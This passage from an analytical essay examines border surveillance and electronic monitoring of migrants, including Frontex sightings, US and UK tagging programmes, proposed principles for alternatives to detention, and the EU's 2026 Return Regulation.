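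Frontex gave a different account of both wrecks in its public statements. It said it spotted the boat near Pylos from a plane the day before the boat sank, alerted the Greek and Italian authorities, and offered Greece further help from the air. It said it also spotted the boat near Cutro from a plane and reported it to Italy the evening before the wreck, but saw no signs of distress. National authorities coordinate rescues at sea, so Frontex can find a boat but has no power to send a rescue ship.

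This answers part of the criticism. In both cases the planes spotted the boats, and people still drowned because no rescue came in time. But it also weakens the case for spending more on detection, since better cameras would not have solved the problem. Frontex's judgement that the Cutro boat was not in distress is also questionable, because an overcrowded boat can be in danger before it shows signs of trouble.

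Chiusi's answer is too sweeping, because a sighting can lead to a rescue. His narrower criticism of EU-funded research is easier to defend. He had found that the projects focused on saving border guards time, money and mental effort, and that their life-saving aims were "marginal at best".

Counts of boats spotted, or even of people pulled from the water, can make a rescue look successful regardless of where the passengers end up. Napolitano cited an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which found more than 2,000 emails between Frontex and the Libyan coast guard over three years. If Frontex reports a boat to Libya and a Libyan crew picks up the passengers, they may escape drowning but end up in the detention camps that the 2021 complaint described.

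## Electronic monitoring instead of immigration detention

Wealthy countries detain migrants, usually while officials examine an asylum claim or arrange a deportation. Some governments now let people live at home if they wear a GPS tag or check in through a phone app, and present this as an alternative to detention (ATD). Ghezelbash and Molnar (2025), in *From Surveillance to Empowerment*, argue that continuous monitoring is often itself a form of detention.

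The report's two authors are Daniel Ghezelbash, of the Kaldor Centre for International Refugee Law in Sydney, and Petra Molnar, of the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. Napolitano and Carolina Gottardo collaborated with them for the International Detention Coalition (IDC), a network that campaigns to end immigration detention, where Napolitano was digital technologies consultant. A week after the report came out, all four shared the byline of a shorter article on Tech Policy Press, *Technology is Turning Immigration Detention into an Invisible Leash* (2025).

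The report draws on laws, public sources and consultations that the IDC led with 158 people in eight regional meetings. The IDC invited experts from NGOs, international organisations and universities, and people with first-hand experience. Such meetings are a good way to learn what governments are planning and how a device affects its wearer. They can't show what share of monitored people suffer harm, because the participants were not a representative sample. The invited groups did not include immigration officials or device manufacturers, so probably few participants defended monitoring. The report keeps participants anonymous, which protects them but makes individual claims harder to check.

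### Three classes of technology

Ghezelbash and Molnar sort the technology by how far it intrudes on a person's life and how much data it collects:

- Surveillance technologies track people continuously, without any action on their part. A GPS ankle monitor, for example, transmits its wearer's location day and night.
- Digital reporting tools collect information when a person checks in, for example by phone at a set time.
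- Digital support services help people with their case or their daily life. They include case management systems, which help caseworkers keep track of legal deadlines, and online directories of nearby lawyers and clinics.

Whether a check-in is reporting or surveillance depends on its design. Entering a PIN at a fixed hour takes a minute, but an app that requires a face scan at unpredictable times can keep someone close to their phone all day.

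The argument that surveillance can be detention is based on a definition of immigration detention as any deprivation of liberty for reasons of migration status, whatever the authorities call it. People who wear an electronic tag are not locked up, but they may face a curfew and penalties for breaking it. In Australia, participants in the consultations described constantly fearing criminal sanctions for coming home late or failing to charge the device.

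This is convincing for a tag combined with a strict curfew, but less so for a tag alone, since the wearer can still go to work, see friends and sleep at home. Ghezelbash and Molnar are cautious in places, writing that monitoring "may" amount to detention, but they conclude that alternatives to detention should not use surveillance technologies at all.

An Australian ruling gives them some support. In 2024 the High Court of Australia found blanket curfews and ankle monitoring unlawful because they were a form of punishment, which only courts may impose under the country's constitution. The government then changed the law so that monitoring can still be a condition of release, but only if a minister first finds that the person poses a substantial risk to the community.

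### The American programme

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, has run the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program since 2004. The programme's contractor is BI Incorporated, which belongs to the private prison company GEO Group. When Ghezelbash and Molnar wrote in 2025, the programme supervised far more people than ICE held in detention. Those supervised included asylum seekers, people awaiting a court decision and people with deportation orders.

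Some people wear a GPS device on the ankle or wrist. Others use SmartLINK, a phone app that checks their face and location, and those without a smartphone may have to answer automated calls that recognise their voice. SmartLINK also carries messages between users and their case managers, so it combines surveillance, reporting and some support. This makes the three classes harder to separate, because users can't easily accept the help and decline the monitoring.

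People in the programme have reported that unpredictable check-ins interrupt their sleep, make it hard to work consistently and discourage them from joining community activities. Molnar and colleagues illustrate the harm with "Mariela", whom they describe as a composite of real accounts. She is a Guatemalan mother in Houston who stops taking her daughter to the park in case her ankle monitor sends the wrong signal. Her story shows what the harm can look like, but not what happened to any one person or how common the harm is.

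The same article criticises paying contractors for each person enrolled, which gives them a reason to want a larger programme. But ICE decides who takes part, so the payments alone don't explain the programme's growth.

### GPS tagging in Britain

The British Home Office ran a pilot in which some asylum seekers had to wear GPS ankle tags as a condition of release from detention. Wearers reported disturbed sleep, skin irritation and stigma. The report also quotes Sam, who came to Britain as a refugee in early childhood and wore a tag while facing deportation. Officials once visited him because the system had wrongly indicated that he had tampered with the tag. He became anxious about leaving the house and felt that he was living in "an outside prison".

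The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, found that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks before the pilot began. In *ADL v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the High Court in London then ruled that GPS tagging had violated the right to privacy. Officials had imposed tags without considering whether each person needed one, and had not carried out mandatory quarterly reviews.

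The High Court had faulted the 2020 phone seizures for a similar reason. The tagging case was decided on privacy grounds, so it didn't settle whether a tag can amount to detention. The Home Office revised its guidance afterwards, but participants in the consultations objected that the new version still permits routine tagging.

Since 2021, Britain has also piloted a much milder tool that lets people on immigration bail check in by app or email, without giving biometric data. The app records a user's location only at check-in and only if the user agrees, and refusing does not count as non-compliance. The Home Office keeps the location record for at most 90 days.

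### The principles

Ghezelbash and Molnar propose ten principles for technology in alternatives to detention. The most fundamental is that no tool may deprive a person of liberty, either alone or together with other requirements. A weekly phone call might be acceptable by itself but not on top of a curfew and daily visits to a police station.

A tool that restricts liberty without removing it must have a clear legal basis, be necessary for the particular person, be the least intrusive option, have a time limit and be reviewed regularly. Blanket tagging fails this test. Tagging someone who has repeatedly absconded could conceivably pass, although the authors expect that surveillance technologies generally will not.

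The principle on consent is stricter, requiring that people know how a tool works and can leave the programme without a penalty. Canada's ReportIn app fell short of the first requirement, because some participants in its pilot did not know that it uses facial recognition.

Consent without penalty is hard to combine with the test of individual necessity, because a government that has decided a restriction is necessary is unlikely to let the person opt out. A strict reading of the consent principle would therefore end compulsory monitoring. Agreement also means little when the alternative is detention, much as it meant little when new arrivals in Italy gave up identity data in exchange for shelter. The British reporting app points to a workable compromise in which people can choose how, but not whether, they report.

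The authors also want a moratorium on algorithms that assess risk to decide who must live under surveillance, until governments can show that the algorithms are accurate, transparent and free of bias. One of their examples is the Status Resolution and Assurance Tool, which the security company Serco developed with the Australian government. Officials use it inside detention centres, for instance to decide who goes to a high-security compound, so it is not a direct example of an algorithm that assigns tags.

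It does show how risk scoring can go wrong. Detainees don't learn their rating and have no way to challenge it. The score also reflects behaviour in detention, so if detention damages someone's mental health, the resulting distress can raise their score and lead to harsher conditions.

The last principle is engagement rather than enforcement. Technology should help people understand and resolve their cases, and migrants should take part in designing it. This would shift money from tags to caseworkers, so the evidence on cost and compliance is important.

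### Cost and compliance

Governments' best argument for monitoring is that it costs less than detention. Ghezelbash and Molnar put the average cost of detention in the United States at $165 a day and accept that SmartLINK is far cheaper. ICE also promotes its tools as effective and less restrictive than detention. A tag at home is clearly better for someone who would otherwise be detained.

ICE saves most of the $165 if it monitors someone it would otherwise have detained. If it would have released that person anyway, monitoring adds a cost and a restriction, which the paper calls "net-widening". The size of the American programme suggests that this happens often, although ICE might well detain some participants if it had more space.

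The evidence that monitoring improves compliance is weaker. The Home Office acknowledged that tagging did not increase compliance in the British pilot. Many people in the pilot were already reporting regularly to officials, and tags might have more effect on people who are more likely to disappear. Still, the Home Office's admission deserves more weight than a campaigner's criticism would, because the department ran the scheme.

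The figures for casework are more encouraging. A caseworker follows a person's case, explains the procedure and helps with needs such as housing, health care and legal advice. The report cites an IDC review in which 13 ATD programmes had compliance rates between 80% and 99.9%. It also cites a 2020 evaluation of pilots in Bulgaria, Cyprus and Poland, where 86% of people remained engaged with immigration procedures and 82% reported better psychological well-being. The European Philanthropic Initiative for Migration, where Napolitano is a forum member, commissioned that evaluation.

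These results show that many people cooperate without a tag, but they do not show that casework works better than tagging. The programmes may have selected people who were likely to cooperate, and the report gives no results for similar people who had no caseworker. Staying engaged with a procedure is also different from leaving the country after a refusal, which governments often care about most. A trial comparing casework, tagging and ordinary reporting among similar people would be much more informative.

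The International Detention Coalition estimates that alternatives to detention can cost up to 80% less than detention. Casework probably costs more per day than an app because caseworkers have to be paid. It could still be cheaper overall if it resolved cases sooner, but the report doesn't include figures that would show whether it is.

### Napolitano's articles of 2026

Napolitano returned to the subject in June 2026 with two articles under her own name on a University of Oxford law faculty blog. In the first, *Alternatives to detention*, she writes that technologies of surveillance and control "should not be used on people on the move". This position is firmer than the principles, which at least in theory allow a restriction when an individual case requires it. She also reports concerns that richer countries were pressing poorer ones to adopt such systems in return for funding or access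 to visa programmes, as part of border externalisation.

Her second article, *Rethinking tech in alternatives to detention*, describes what governments could do instead. Colombia, which hosts about 2.8 million refugees and migrants from Venezuela, relies on giving people legal status rather than detaining them. Belgium has a government department for alternatives to detention that uses individual casework, and the country recently passed a law to end the immigration detention of children. In Spain, the refugee organisation CEAR offers an app with updates on asylum cases, maps of nearby services and information about language courses.

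Colombia's approach largely removes the need for monitoring, because people with legal status aren't facing deportation. For the same reason, a government determined to deport someone can learn little from it. Belgium is a closer comparison with the American and British programmes, but Napolitano gives no compliance figures for it. The Spanish app could make either approach work better, though it can't replace detention by itself.

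Support tools can also endanger the people they serve. Napolitano mentions a cyberattack on a World Food Programme platform that exposed the personal data of more than 600,000 households in Gaza. A case management system may hold someone's address, medical history and asylum claim, so it needs at least as much protection as a location database. Napolitano insists that digital tools must never replace human relationships, which rules out using an app as a cheap substitute for a caseworker.

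### The EU's Return Regulation

In the first of her June articles, Napolitano warned that new EU laws were "creating openings for intrusive technologies". One of these laws was the "rushed-through" Returns Regulation (officially the Return Regulation), which sets common rules for deporting people who have no right to stay. Around two in three people ordered to leave the EU do not depart, according to an EU figure in China Daily's *EU tightens migration chain as return rules approved* (2026).

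The European Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026 by 418 votes to 218, as it announced in *New EU system for return of illegally staying third country nationals* (2026). Member states gave final approval on 1 October. InfoEUROPA's *Reglamento retorno de los nacionales de terceros países en situación irregular* (2026) lists the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/2280, published on 15 October. It came into force the next day, as Castellaneta (2026) reported in *The Return Regulation comes into force today*. The rules on electronic monitoring apply only from October 2027, twelve months later.

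The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the text as Parliament adopted it in June, before final legal and linguistic editing. It lists electronic monitoring as an alternative to detention, alongside a financial deposit. Officials must consider each person's circumstances and give reasons for their decision, and a court must review the decision on the person's application or on its own initiative. These safeguards would rule out a policy as automatic as the one in the British pilot.

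Other provisions weaken them. Officials considering monitoring must take into account the risk that a person will abscond. The law presumes this risk, unless proven otherwise, for anyone who entered a member state without authorisation, which probably covers many of the people facing return. People who do not comply with monitoring can be detained, so they cannot refuse it without risking a penalty. The article on monitoring sets no maximum duration and no timetable for repeated reviews, whereas authorities must ensure that detention is reviewed at least every six months.

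Monitoring can also follow detention instead of replacing it. Detention is generally limited to 24 months, with up to six more in certain circumstances, and authorities may still impose monitoring after that. A person could therefore spend 30 months in detention and then have to wear a tag. The International Detention Coalition had criticised the Council's earlier negotiating position for promoting electronic monitoring as an "alternative", and this provision shows why that label can mislead.

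The regulation also allows officials to search for and seize electronic devices where necessary and proportionate for a return. British officers had no comparable power in the 2020 phone case.

The regulation permits electronic monitoring but does not require it, so Napolitano's word "openings" is accurate. A member state could use tags only for people it would otherwise detain, or it could tag people it would previously have had to release without conditions. Her description of the law as "rushed-through" is more debatable, since the Commission proposed it in 2025.
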